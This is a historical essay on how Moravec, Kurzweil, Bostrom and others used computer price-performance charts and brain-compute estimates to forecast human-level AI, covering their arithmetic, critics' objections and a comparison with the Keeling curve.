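# Computer-power charts of the 1980s and 1990s as early evidence for AI risk

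## What a hardware-extrapolation chart claims

Between the 1970s and the early 2000s, a few researchers and writers tried to use the growth of computer power to predict when machine intelligence would arrive. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil both relied on hardware-extrapolation charts. They plotted past computer power, extended the trend into the future, and compared it with an estimate of the human brain's computing power. Their forecast was the year in which the trend line reached the brain's level. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction novelist, argued from the same trend.

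Such dates bear on AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes catastrophe or escapes human control. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec reported that many long-time AI researchers expected fully intelligent machines to take a few centuries. He expected home computers to have the necessary hardware before 2030. A danger that close would have been a problem for people already working in the field.

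### Reading the curve

The vertical axis of the chart gives computing speed. Moravec used MIPS, millions of instructions per second, where an instruction is one elementary step of a program, such as adding two numbers. More recent work counts FLOP, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, and measures speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The units do not convert exactly, but in practice people treat them as roughly equivalent. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom converted Moravec's 100 million MIPS for the brain into 10¹⁴ operations per second, counting each instruction as one operation. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), a set of responses that the economist Robin Hanson opened, Anders Sandberg objected that a MIPS rating depends heavily on the test program and the processor's design. Moravec answered that the standard test suites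 usually agree to better than a factor of two. That difference is small on a chart that spans many factors of a thousand.

The axis has to be logarithmic to hold such a range, because on an ordinary axis a century of computing would look like a flat line with a spike at the end. Equal distances on a logarithmic axis represent equal multiples, and each major division on Moravec's chart is a factor of a thousand. Steady exponential growth therefore appears as a straight line, and its slope gives the doubling time. Ten doublings multiply speed by 1,024, so computer speed that doubles every year rises by about one major division in a decade, and speed that doubles every two years takes two decades to rise as far.

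The choice of axis affects what a reader notices. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) plots the number of computers on the Internet on both an ordinary and a logarithmic axis. Growth seems to begin abruptly in the mid-1990s on the ordinary axis, while the logarithmic axis shows the number already rising for years before that.

Moravec's plot of 150 machines from 1900 to 1997 bends slightly upward, because the doubling time shrank from two years after the Second World War to 18 months in the 1980s and about 12 months in the late 1990s. Kurzweil found the same bend with 49 machines. Anyone extending the line therefore has to choose among the latest slope, an average of past slopes, and a continued bend, and cannot make that choice from the data alone.

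Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, wrote about something narrower than all the growth that people often call Moore's law. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) asked how many components a manufacturer should put on a chip to make each component as cheap as possible. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and package over more of them, but eventually so many chips come out faulty that the cost per component rises again. In 1965 that cost was lowest at about 50 components per chip. This number had been doubling every year, and Moore projected that it would reach 65,000 by 1975. The projection rested on a line through five points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, and in 1975 Moore lowered the projected rate to a doubling every two years. The museum adds that the forecast became self-fulfilling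 because chip makers told their engineers to keep up with it.

Moravec and Kurzweil plotted price-performance, the computing speed that a fixed sum of money buys, usually $1,000. Denser chips and better processor designs raise price-performance, and it also rose earlier, when relays replaced gears and vacuum tubes replaced relays. A price-performance series can therefore start with the mechanical calculators of 1900, some sixty years before anyone sold a chip. Kurzweil counted integrated circuits as the fifth technology to carry the trend. If so, price-performance could keep rising by some other means after Moore's law ended, which he expected to happen by 2019. Bostrom proposed using the name "Moore's law" for the broader trend in computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar. He also noted that people who cite the law may mean a doubling time of one year, two years, or whatever the latest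 data suggest. An argument "from Moore's law" is therefore ambiguous about the doubling time, the number that matters most for the predicted date.

### From a curve to a danger

Getting from such a plot to a warning about AI takes four steps:

1. Computer power keeps growing.
2. It reaches the brain's level on some date.
3. Machines of human ability follow.
4. Such machines are dangerous.

A chart of computer power is direct evidence only of past growth. Whether that growth continues depends on physics and economics, and informed people disagreed about it. Moravec recalled that in the mid-1970s experienced engineers wrote article after article explaining why chip progress was about to stop, but it sped up instead. Bostrom doubted that Moore's law had much predictive power beyond the next fifteen years or so. Still, a long and regular record is good support for the claim that growth will continue.

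To say when computers will reach the brain's level, the forecaster also needs a brain-equivalent estimate, a figure from outside the chart for the computer speed thought sufficient to do what a human brain does. Bostrom multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 connections each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits a signal, and rounded the product to 10¹⁷ operations per second. Moravec instead scaled up from computer programs that do roughly the work of the retina, and his estimate was a thousand times lower. Piekniewski, a later critic of Kurzweil, accepts the curve completely in *Singularity missed* (2024) and says the problem lies in the labels that equate a computing speed with the brain of a particular animal.

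The claim that capable machines will follow once the hardware exists is even less connected to the plotted data. Moravec made the strongest version of this claim in *Power and Presence* (1998), where he wrote that growing computer power sets the pace at which intelligent machines arrive. Others who used the same curves were more cautious. Kurzweil called sufficient hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition", and Bostrom wrote that superintelligence also needs software. In Edge's *The Singularity*, Kurzweil said that many observers accepted the hardware forecast, and that the real controversy was whether anyone would have the software.

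Moravec's examples of ability rising with computer speed were chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting. Hanson objected that many AI researchers had long avoided those fields because they saw them as limited by processor speed. They had instead chosen problems they thought were limited by how much information about the world a program had been given, he said, and there was no particular reason to expect ability on such problems to rise with computer speed. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if researchers suddenly received enormous machines, but maintained that computer power set the pace of progress at the time. Neither had measurements across many kinds of task that could settle the question.

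Records of computing speed have no bearing on danger. Two people could accept the same forecast and disagree about whether to fear it, as Kurzweil's exchanges with Bill Joy show. Joy, a computer scientist, had argued in *Wired* that some kinds of technology were so hazardous that people should give them up. Kurzweil usually defended Joy's view that the technologies were feasible, but he rejected the proposed remedy and expected superhuman intelligence to remain part of human civilisation.

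### The date formula

The arithmetic behind the forecasts is short. If present power is *P* and it doubles every *D* years, then after *t* years it is *P* × 2^(*t*/*D*). Setting that equal to the brain estimate and solving for *t* gives

**arrival year = start year + doubling time × log₂(brain estimate ÷ present power)**

The logarithm to base 2 is simply the number of doublings still to go.

Suppose, using invented round numbers, that $1,000 buys 10⁹ operations per second in 2000, that matching a brain takes 10¹⁵, and that the computing power $1,000 buys doubles every 18 months. The machine in 2000 is a million times too slow. Closing that gap takes 19.9 doublings, or about 30 years, so a $1,000 machine would match the brain's computing power in about 2030.

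Now suppose the brain estimate was ten times too low. A factor of ten is only 3.3 doublings, so the date moves by five years, to 2035. The same sum with other values gives:

| Brain estimate (operations per second) | Doubling every year | Doubling every 18 months | Doubling every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 2017 | 2025 | 2033 |
| 10¹⁵ | 2020 | 2030 | 2040 |
| 10¹⁶ | 2023 | 2035 | 2047 |
| 10¹⁸ | 2030 | 2045 | 2060 |

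Enormous disagreements about the brain's computing power, shown down each column, change the projected date by a decade or two. A modest disagreement about the doubling time, shown across each row, changes it by as much or more, because the doubling time scales the whole wait.

In the published forecasts, too, large changes in the brain estimate move the date by relatively few years. Bostrom started from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, at 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. With Moravec's brain estimate, the hardware would arrive between 2004 and 2008, depending on whether a doubling took 12 or 18 months; with an estimate a thousand times higher, it would arrive between 2015 and 2024. (The formula gives 2004 to 2007 and 2014 to 2022, so Bostrom seems to have rounded slightly.) Bostrom remarked that a further tenfold increase would "merely add three to five years", which is 3.3 doublings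 at 12 or 18 months each. Kurzweil made the same point about errors of whole orders of magnitude. Kurzweil's later appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), gives 10¹⁶ calculations per second for reproducing what the brain's regions do and 10¹⁹ for simulating every neuron in detail, a difference of only ten years at one doubling a year. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) recalls that Moravec's own brain estimate rose tenfold between the mid-1980s and the late 1990s, but the predicted date stayed at around 2030 because computing costs had fallen faster than expected.

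The forecast date also depends on which computer the forecaster has in mind. If speed rises in proportion to price, a $10 million machine reaches any given level 13.3 doublings before a $1,000 one does, or 20 years earlier at 18 months per doubling. Moravec based his forecast on the cheap machine because he thought nobody would tie up a rare supercomputer to do what any person can do. Bostrom estimated when the best supercomputers would be fast enough, then allowed up to another decade before AI researchers could use anything as fast.

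The date is therefore not very sensitive to the estimate of the brain's power. If the brain is ten times more powerful than Moravec thought, the date moves back by 3.3 doublings, which is only a few years. But the formula has no term for ability. It gives the year in which a certain speed becomes available, and the forecaster assumes that human-level performance comes with it. In the exchange with Hanson, Moravec worked a toy example much like the one above, with computers of 100 MIPS in year 1, a requirement of 100 million MIPS and a yearly doubling. Full AI arrived in year 20, as soon as the machines were fast enough, because the example assumed that researchers would have made the necessary discoveries by then. If that assumption is wrong, nothing in the arithmetic limits how large the error in the date can be.

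The charts compared the brain with running compute, the speed needed to operate a finished system. They also left out training compute, the total number of operations used to produce a machine-learning system, a gap that became clear only later. Testing whether ability follows computation would have required plotting a capability measure, such as a chess rating or a benchmark score, against the computation used to achieve it. Moravec had one such series, for chess. Broader evidence came only with scaling laws, fitted formulas that give a model's prediction error from its size, data and training compute.

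### The Keeling curve, and what "credible" means

The Keeling curve, the record of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, is a useful comparison because it did become the symbol of a danger. In March 1958, an instrument set up for Charles David Keeling of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography on Mauna Loa, in Hawaii, recorded 313 parts per million on its first day, according to Monroe, in *The History of the Keeling Curve*. By 1960 Keeling could report that the level was rising. It reached 432 in May 2026, according to UC San Diego's *Annual Carbon Dioxide Peak Reaches 432 Parts per Million* (2026). Keeling measured the gas directly, and a physical theory of its effects already existed. The American Institute of Physics' *The Carbon Dioxide Greenhouse Effect* (2026) traces the theory to Svante Arrhenius, who calculated in 1896 that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth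 by 5 to 6°C. In 1956 the physicist Gilbert Plass, with better data and a digital computer, got 3 to 4°C. Both calculations were crude and many scientists rejected them, but they estimated how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause. Outside chess, the people who drew hardware-extrapolation charts had no comparable figure for how much ability a doubling of computer power would add.

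The practical test of whether the early charts made AI risk credible is uptake. Researchers take up a risk when they publish on it and change what they work on because of it. Institutions such as universities, companies and foundations do so when they pay for that work or change their own rules, and governments do so when they commission assessments, spend money or legislate. A risk can be real without uptake. Agreement about a date doesn't count as uptake, since a person may expect human-level machines by 2030 and look forward to them.

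By this test the warming theory gained credibility slowly, even with a measured curve to support it. A prominent group of scientists warned in 1965 that rising carbon dioxide might bring marked changes in climate by 2000, and Monroe writes that by the early 1970s Keeling's record had helped to launch a research programme on the subject. But in 1970 the veteran climatologist Helmut Landsberg wrote that the likely warming, at worst perhaps 2°C over 400 years, "can hardly be called cataclysmic" (quoted by the American Institute of Physics). A decade or more of indifference to a chart is therefore, on its own, weak evidence that the chart was bad.

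## Moravec's first brain estimates, 1976 to 1988

Moravec began comparing computers with brains in the 1970s, as a doctoral student at the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. He was building a robot cart that steered by television camera, and the laboratory's computer was far too slow. Moravec (1998) recalled in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* that each camera image had about a million points. Touching every point took seconds, finding a few extended patterns took minutes, and matching the views from two eyes took hours, whereas human vision does far more than that every tenth of a second.

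John McCarthy, the laboratory's founder and Moravec's adviser, worked on programs that reason. Such programs already beat people in some specialised areas. McCarthy thought existing computers lacked only the right programs. Moravec remembered him joking that the missing breakthroughs would take two Newtons and three Einsteins.

In May 1976, Moravec argued in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* that AI researchers' computers were about a million times too weak, that this explained the field's disappointing progress, and that the gap could close in ten years. Intelligence had evolved separately in vertebrates and in octopuses and squid, so he thought it could not be extraordinarily hard to build. He compared AI with early aviation, where flight was very difficult with a weak engine. With enough power, he argued, even a roof shingle will fly, and designers can refine the aerodynamics afterwards.

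### Two routes to a factor of a million

Moravec's first estimate compared human vision with the PDP-10, a Digital Equipment Corporation mainframe that was the standard machine in AI laboratories. Biologists partly understood the nerve cells near the retina, which apply simple operations across the image, such as picking out edges or motion. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so Moravec treated each operation as covering a picture of a million points. The visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of cells that performs one operation, so he assumed it performs a thousand operations on each image. The eye handles about ten images a second. By this estimate, human vision does 1,000 × 10 = 10,000 operations a second, each on a million points.

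A PDP-10 running tightly written machine code needed at least 10 seconds for one such operation on a picture of 256 by 256 points, or about a sixteenth of a million. A million points would therefore take 160 seconds. By this estimate, human vision is 10,000 × 160 = 1.6 million times faster than the computer. Moravec reasoned that a program need not apply every operation to every part of every picture, so he divided this figure by ten and rounded down to 100,000 PDP-10s.

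The second estimate covered the whole nervous system and used information theory. Moravec defined the "compute power" of a system by how many different states it could move to next, and how fast. For *N* equally likely next states and a time *t* for each change, the formula is

**compute power = log₂(*N*) ÷ *t***

and the unit is bits per second. In one microsecond a PDP-10 could carry out one of 2⁵ instructions, using one of 2⁴ accumulators (fast internal stores) and one of 2¹⁸ memory locations. That makes 27 bits per microsecond, or 27 million bits a second. But many sequences of instructions end in the same state, and after correcting for this Moravec got 8.5 million. For the brain he assumed 40 billion neurons, each either firing or not firing, and each able to change once a millisecond. This gives 40 trillion bits a second, between 1.5 and 5 million times the figure for the PDP-10, depending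 on whether one applies the correction. Moravec called it about a million.

The two results are consistent, since vision is only part of what the brain does, but their agreement is weaker support than it appears. The information measure counts the variety of states a system can pass through, whether or not the changes accomplish anything, so a device that switched at random would score very high. The score also depends heavily on how the machine is described. Moravec pointed out that a processor made of 100,000 switching devices could reach a trillion bits a second, one-fortieth of his figure for the brain, if someone rewired it for each new task. Most of the millionfold gap therefore came from running software on a general-purpose computer.

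### Human equivalence for a million dollars

A PDP-10 had cost about half a million dollars when new, so buying 100,000 of them was unrealistic. Moravec hoped microprocessors would make that much computing power affordable. He plotted the price of a transistor, which had fallen from $100 around 1950 to $1 in 1960 and 8 cents in 1965. Counting gains in speed and reliability, he found a tenfold fall every five years. He thought prices could fall a hundredfold in five years when a product reached a mass market, as transistor radios had in the early 1960s. Because manufacturers were about to put small processors into stoves, washing machines and cars, he forecast a hundredfold fall in the cost of computing over the next five years and the usual tenfold fall over the five after that.

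In bulk, an LSI-11, a small processor, cost under $500, and extra memory cost another $500, so $1,000 bought a machine somewhat less powerful than a PDP-10. Moravec estimated that a million of these machines, costing $1 billion, would match a human brain. A $1 million budget bought only a thousand of them in 1976, but it would buy the equivalent of a million after a thousandfold fall in price. That put human equivalence within reach in about 1986, though on the steady trend alone the fall would have taken until 1991. To let a million processors exchange messages, Moravec extended a sorting network that K. E. Batcher had designed, and he sketched programming languages that could divide work among them.

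Moravec (1978) published a popular version, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, in the science fiction magazine *Analog*. It added a chart that plotted animals and machines by computing power and memory. The Cray, one of the fastest scientific computers of the time, was about level with a bee, and a human was tens of thousands of times higher. The two parts of a hardware-extrapolation chart were now in print as separate figures, one showing prices falling over time and the other comparing machines with brains.

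### McCarthy's objections

McCarthy replied in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, a file dated 29 May 1976, seventeen days after the essay's date. He doubted Moravec's conclusions in general. He saw no guarantee that current AI ideas could produce human-level intelligence or vision even with a billion times the present processing power, a thousand times more than Moravec was asking for. He also thought that present computers, if programmed well enough, could achieve human-level intelligence and perhaps human-level vision. Yet he allowed that the shortest path to AI "may well include the million-fold increase" that Moravec proposed.

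These positions are consistent if AI was held back by a lack of ideas. Faster machines would not guarantee AI without the right ideas, but they might help people find them, and an old machine might then be enough. McCarthy could therefore have supported buying bigger computers while rejecting Moravec's date.

Moravec had also written that researchers already knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems and lacked only the machines to run them. McCarthy called this "simply false" and used Moravec's numbers to propose a test. A thousand operations at 160 seconds each take 160,000 seconds, so a PDP-10 should be able to process one picture fully in about 44 hours. The KL-10, a newer model, would take 32,000 seconds, or about nine hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time on his project, so if a brute-force solution to vision existed, he should have been able to demonstrate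 it, slowly, on the computers he had.

This is a strong objection, because a slow computer makes a known method take longer but doesn't make it fail. Moravec's best answer was that slow computers keep researchers from finding the method. In the 1978 version he wrote that his cart program took several minutes to process each image. He often needed tens of images to see whether a change had helped, so each experiment took hours. Many promising ideas would have made the program another ten or a hundred times slower, and he could not reasonably try them. But this argument is about the pace of research, and it implies that the solutions had not yet been found. Moravec still repeated the sentence about known brute-force solutions unchanged.

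The record of AI up to then could not settle the matter. In *Robots That Rove*, Moravec (1984) explained that the power available to AI programs had not kept up with the growth in computing. Institutions had used the gains for conveniences such as time sharing, graphics and personal machines, and had spread them over more users. He blamed this for AI's disappointing progress over the previous 15 years. If so, the power available to AI programs had hardly varied, and nobody could have observed whether their ability varied with it. Moravec's theory and McCarthy's both predict slow progress on machines of constant power. Moravec did not yet have a series of results from faster machines, but the 1978 essay does include one. In March 1977 a chess program won the Minnesota Open on a computer about 20 times as fast as those that had previously played chess.

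Moravec and McCarthy do not seem to have persuaded each other. In a 1998 reply now on the site of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Moravec wrote that McCarthy and others had made a "giant mistake" in trying to get full intelligence by copying only the conscious surface of human thought. He argued that most of our intuitive ability is unconscious and needs trillions of operations a second as well as a vast store of knowledge.

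### From ten years to forty

The ten-year forecast assumed that someone would pay for the machine. Moravec said in 2004 that he had imagined an effort on the scale of the Apollo Moon programme, costing a few billion dollars. By the end of the 1970s it was clear that no such project would happen. He then thought that an effort like that of the nuclear weapons laboratories could produce a powerful enough supercomputer in about 20 years.

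In 1984 Moravec still predicted that computers would match the brain in 20 years. He again estimated that computer vision was 100,000 times too slow. He took the whole brain to be ten times larger than the visual system, which made the typical laboratory machine a million times too weak, as in 1976. He now believed that speed per constant dollar grew a thousandfold each decade, which would close that gap in two decades instead of the three needed at the hundredfold rate of his 1976 price curve.

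Moravec made a more careful estimate in *Mind Children* (Harvard University Press, 1988). He again started from the retina, the best understood large circuit in the human nervous system, and compared it with the steps that computer-vision programs use to detect edges and motion. He estimated that matching the retina's results at its speed would take a billion operations a second. Scaling up by the number of neurons gave ten trillion operations a second for the whole brain. In a later work, *The Universal Robot*, he equated these figures to one Cray 2 supercomputer for the retina and ten thousand for the brain. That ratio is of the same order as the 5,000 implied by his 1984 neuron counts, which were 20 million for the retina and 100 billion for the nervous system of an animal with near-human behaviour.

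This method is better than the information measure of 1976 because it compares a program with a piece of nervous tissue doing the same job. Its weak step is the multiplication, which assumes that a neuron anywhere in the brain does about as much computing as one in the retina. Nobody could check this for tissue whose function was unknown. Moravec later scaled by volume instead, which raised the estimate to 100 trillion.

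Other methods gave wider ranges. Merkle (1989), in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, worked from the brain's power supply. According to *Energetics of the brain and AI*, Merkle assumed that 10 watts were available and that a nerve signal uses 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules each time it jumps between two nodes of Ranvier, the gaps in a nerve fibre's insulation. Dividing the power by the energy per jump gives 2 × 10¹⁵ jumps a second. He took this to be roughly the number of operations at synapses, the connections between neurons, and estimated a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁶ operations a second. The estimate in *Mind Children* is at the bottom of that range. If computer power doubles every 18 months, the top of the range would delay Moravec's dates by 15 years.

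If the historical rate of improvement continued, Moravec projected, supercomputers costing $10 million would reach ten trillion operations a second before 2010, and personal computers costing $1,000 would reach the same speed by 2030. His main forecasts up to then were:

| Written | Speed needed for human equivalence | Machine | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | A million PDP-10s, about 10¹² operations per second | $1 million system | About 1986 |
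| 1984 | A million medium-sized computers | Computers used for AI research | About 2004 |
| 1988 | 10¹³ operations per second | $10 million supercomputer | Before 2010 |
| 1988 | 10¹³ operations per second | $1,000 personal computer | By 2030 |

The tenfold rise in Moravec's brain estimate explains little of the delay. In 1976 he expected $1 million to buy 10¹² operations per second by 1986, or a million operations per second per dollar. In 1988 he expected $10 million to buy 10¹³ operations per second shortly before 2010. That is the same price-performance, more than twenty years later than he had first forecast. The other twenty years of delay, from 2010 to 2030, come from waiting for a $1,000 computer instead of a $10 million one.

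Part of the slip came from the starting price. In 1976 Moravec thought $1,000 already bought nearly the power of a PDP-10. But he recalled in 2004 that in the mid-1980s, computers as powerful as the million-dollar machines of the 1970s still cost tens of thousands of dollars. If that is right, his starting price was more than ten times too low. Growth in computing is usually the safest step in these arguments, but here it was the first to go wrong, because he had plotted the price of transistors and assumed that the price of whole computers would follow.

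None of this troubled McCarthy, who read the manuscript for the publisher and recommended it. His *Review of Moravec's Mind Children* (1986) called the extrapolations of computer power "rather dull, though not inaccurate" and described them as well known. He wanted Moravec to be franker about wishful thinking elsewhere in the book. McCarthy could accept the curve because he had never thought it determined when AI would arrive.

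### What *Mind Children* predicted

Readers disagree about whether the book's forecast failed. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), the AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky read it as a prediction of human-level AI by about 2010, and so as an early failure of forecasts based on brain estimates. Several readers objected in the comments. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, called this reading uncharitable and probably a misreading of the sentence about the $10 million supercomputer. He took the surrounding text to mean that AI would transform the world somewhere between 2010 and 2030, with broad error bars. Jacob Cannell, agreeing with a comment by the researcher Carl Shulman, called Yudkowsky's reading a straw man.

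The essayist Gwern Branwen added that Moravec treated cheap hardware as a prerequisite for starting the real research, but Branwen's evidence was a chart from 1998. Yudkowsky answered that Moravec might have revised a wrong argument by then, after ten more years had made the original prediction look less likely. That objection is fair, so only the 1988 text and descriptions of it can show what Moravec originally argued.

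They count against the 2010 reading. The book opens, as Kirkus Reviews (1988) quoted it, with the sentence "I believe that robots with human intelligence will be common within fifty years". That means by 2038. One commenter cited page 68 for human equivalence in 40 years, or 2028. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who skimmed the book during the argument, found that the 40 years referred to computing power in a personal computer, and that machines would surpass humans in every important way within 50. A description of the book at the Social Science Research Council also has human equivalence within forty years, and extends it from reasoning to perceiving and acting in the world. Moravec himself summarised the forecast in 1998 as humanlike performance in $10,000 personal computers in forty years. (The price in the book's own projection was $1,000.)

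The year 2010 was the latest date for the first supercomputer that was fast enough. It is also a date for AI only if AI appears as soon as any machine is fast enough. Moravec came close to assuming this in 1978, when he supposed that software would keep pace with hardware and that machines able to think as well as humans would begin to appear in ten years. By 1988 he was tying human-level robots to cheap computers, which were several decades away. The most defensible reading is that he expected these robots between about 2028 and 2038, so his forecast could not yet be checked when Yudkowsky wrote.

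### Replacement as good news

Moravec openly predicted that machines would outcompete humans. In the *Analog* version he wrote that however benevolent the machines were, "homo sapiens will simply be outclassed". He argued that machines would cost less to produce and maintain than humans, work tirelessly, live in space without expensive habitats, and redesign themselves. Societies with more machines and fewer people would grow faster, until the ratio of people to machines approached zero. In 1984 he wrote that intelligent machines "threaten our existence" because they would occupy the same ecological niche as humans.

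By most definitions this is AI risk, since humans lose control of the future, but Moravec recommended it. He argued that people must die and live on only through their children and their culture, so they should be glad if that culture becomes as capable as possible. The machines would take along whatever humans valued, perhaps including a record of human minds and genes from which they could recreate people.

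He also thought that if the United States halted technological development, it would lose either to the Soviet military or to its trading partners. If all of humanity halted, he thought, a virus, asteroid or other disaster would eventually wipe it out, because only a large and growing civilisation could detect and survive such things. For anyone who disliked being left behind, he proposed moving human minds into computers. A surgeon would replace the brain with a simulation, one small clump of neurons at a time, while the patient stayed awake.

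Moravec took the same tone in *Mind Children*. In passages collected in organism.earth's *All quotes from Hans Moravec's Mind Children*, he described a future in which the human race has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny", and said this would be "not oblivion" but a "postbiological" future. He expected people and machines to be partners for a time, but thought that in the long run it would matter little whether humans remained involved. Kirkus Reviews wrote that in Moravec's future "the robots won't take over".

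## Moravec's 1998 charts and the evidence from chess

Moravec set out his argument most fully in the late 1990s, in the paper *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* and the book *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind*. The two works share four charts. One plots the price-performance of computers since 1900, and another ranks machines and animals by speed and memory. These two are ordinary hardware extrapolation. The other two show how fast AI researchers' computers were and how well chess programs played. Moravec used them to argue that AI programs improve at about the pace at which AI researchers get faster computers, a step that ordinary hardware extrapolation leaves out.

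### A century of price-performance

The main chart is the price-performance plot of 150 machines described earlier. Moravec estimates that calculators improved a thousandfold between 1900 and 1940, doubling every four years, and that computers improved a millionfold between 1940 and 1980, doubling every two years, before the pace quickened further. Moravec (1998), in *Faster than exponential growth in computing power*, credits students in a computer architecture class at New York University with the data for 1987 to 1994.

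The early part of the curve is open to dispute. In *The Progress of Computing*, the economist William Nordhaus (2002) found only small gains in the century before the Second World War, perhaps a factor of ten. If he was right, the line was nearly flat before the war and then bent upward more sharply than Moravec drew it. This hardly affects the forecast, which depends on the slope of the later part of the curve.

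Moravec put the human brain at 100 million MIPS. A personal computer of 1997 ran at a little over 100 MIPS, so it was about a million times too slow, or 20 doublings short. The gap would close in 2017 if speed doubled every year, in 2027 if it doubled every 18 months, and in 2037 if it doubled every two years. Since Moravec believed speed was doubling every year, his forecast of "before 2030" seems to allow about a decade more than this calculation requires.

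### The retina as a yardstick

Moravec based the estimate of 100 million MIPS on the retina, as he had in 1988, but scaled up by volume instead of by number of neurons. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or one movement. The retina makes about a million such detections at a time and repeats them ten times a second. Matching it therefore takes 100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 1 billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS. Moravec took the brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS.

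His factor of 100,000 is rough. He described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, but did not say what volume he had used. A full square centimetre of that thickness is one thirty-thousandth of the brain's volume, so the true factor could be anything above 30,000.

Moravec's chart of speed and memory provides a second, weak piece of evidence for his estimate of how fast the brain computes. He assumed that each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses stores about one byte, which gives 100 million megabytes. Computers had long had about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS of speed, and by his estimates the brain has the same ratio. The evidence is weak because the ratio in computers comes from what customers want. Moravec explained that a machine with one megabyte per MIPS takes about a second to run through its memory, which suits human users. This is a reason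 to expect similar ratios in machines that deal with people.

In the commentary that Hanson opened, Sandberg worried less about MIPS as a unit than about the retina. It is a highly optimised tissue with a repetitive structure, and it has to be flat to work. The cortex is a dense three-dimensional network and might compute far more. Sandberg also preferred to compare numbers of neurons, which make the brain only 1,000 to 10,000 times larger than the retina. (That would lower the estimate to between 1 and 10 million MIPS, although Sandberg wrote that Moravec's figure was too small.)

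Sandberg's separate calculation from the cortex gave a higher number. He grouped the cortex's neurons into about 10⁸ columns and assumed that each column connects to 1% of the others, which makes 10¹⁴ links. If each link carries 100 signals a second and each signal takes one instruction, the total is 10¹⁶ instructions a second, or 10 billion MIPS. That is a hundred times Moravec's estimate and would delay his predicted date by 7 to 13 years, depending on how quickly computer power doubles.

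Moravec agreed that the retina was not typical of the brain and said he would use another part if he had a program that did that part's job. He defended scaling by volume, arguing that two small neurons use about as much of a body's resources as one neuron twice the size, so natural selection should favour the most computing per unit of volume, however many cells that takes. He could not say whether the retina does more or less computing per unit of volume than the rest of the brain.

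Another reader, Paul Hughes, suggested that microtubules, tiny structures inside each neuron, also compute, and that the estimate should rise at least a hundredfold. Moravec's method has an advantage here because he compared the output of the whole retina with that of a program, so the comparison already includes whatever goes on inside the cells. Someone who counts neurons or signals has to know which processes matter. But Moravec had no program to compare with the rest of the brain.

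### Vision tasks at 1, 10 and 100 MIPS

Critics of hardware-extrapolation charts often complain that the charts had no link to ability. Moravec's paper did offer one. It opens with a ladder of tasks from 30 years of computer vision:

| Speed | What a program can do | Moravec's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 MIPS | Track a white line or spot on a mottled background | Real-time vision programs |
| 10 MIPS | Follow complex grey patches | Smart bombs, cruise missiles, early self-driving vans |
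| 100 MIPS | Follow moderately unpredictable features such as roads | Long drives by Navlab, Carnegie Mellon's robot vehicle |
| 1,000 MIPS | Sense the rough three-dimensional layout of a space | Stereo vision programs, including his own |
| 10,000 MIPS | Find three-dimensional objects in clutter | Programs that took about an hour at 10 MIPS |

The example in the last row meets the test McCarthy set in 1976, when he argued that a slow computer should be able to demonstrate a known method slowly. Existing programs could pick objects out of a cluttered bin in about an hour on a 10-MIPS machine, so a machine a thousand times faster would need less than four seconds.

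Still, Moravec picked the ladder's examples in hindsight. He gave the programs no scores, so the ladder does not show how much vision improves with each tenfold increase in speed, and he did not list tasks that programs had failed at the same speeds. Researchers also had better methods by the time they had faster machines, and the list does not show how much of the progress came from each. It ends at 10,000 MIPS, where Moravec said the data faded, and his estimate for the brain is 10,000 times higher.

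Moravec also discussed two fields outside vision, reading printed text and recognising speech. Programs that could read most printed text appeared at the end of the 1980s, when widely available computers reached 10 MIPS. They used hand-built detectors for parts of letters. Once computers passed 100 MIPS, programs began to learn typefaces from examples. In 1992 Raj Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon demonstrated Sphinx II, a speech recogniser with a vocabulary of several thousand words, on a 15-MIPS workstation with 100 MIPS of special signal-processing circuits. Sphinx II had learned from hundreds of hours of speech by thousands of volunteers.

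These cases brought Moravec close to the later idea of training compute. He noticed that programs took months or years to train, while customers received copies that were already trained. He suggested that robot makers could train their programs on supercomputers perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's processor, then copy the results into each robot. He saw that producing a skill may take far more computation than using it, although his charts did not include training.

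### The big freeze

AI's poor record was an obvious objection to Moravec's thesis. In *Progress in Robotics*, a review of *Robot* for the newsletter of the Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics, James Case (2000) found little in the history of AI to support it. Moravec answered the objection with a chart labelled "The big freeze". Between 1960 and 1990, general computer power grew a hundred thousandfold, but the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS, which he rated as barely insect level.

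AI programs ran at about the same speed from the mid-1960s to the late 1980s because, each time computing became cheaper, laboratories bought cheaper machines for more people. Moravec recalled that defence funding gave AI researchers access to $10 million computers in the mid-1960s. They had $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. Moravec told Hanson that McCarthy and others had also contributed, to a lesser extent, by teaching generations of students that they did not need more computing power.

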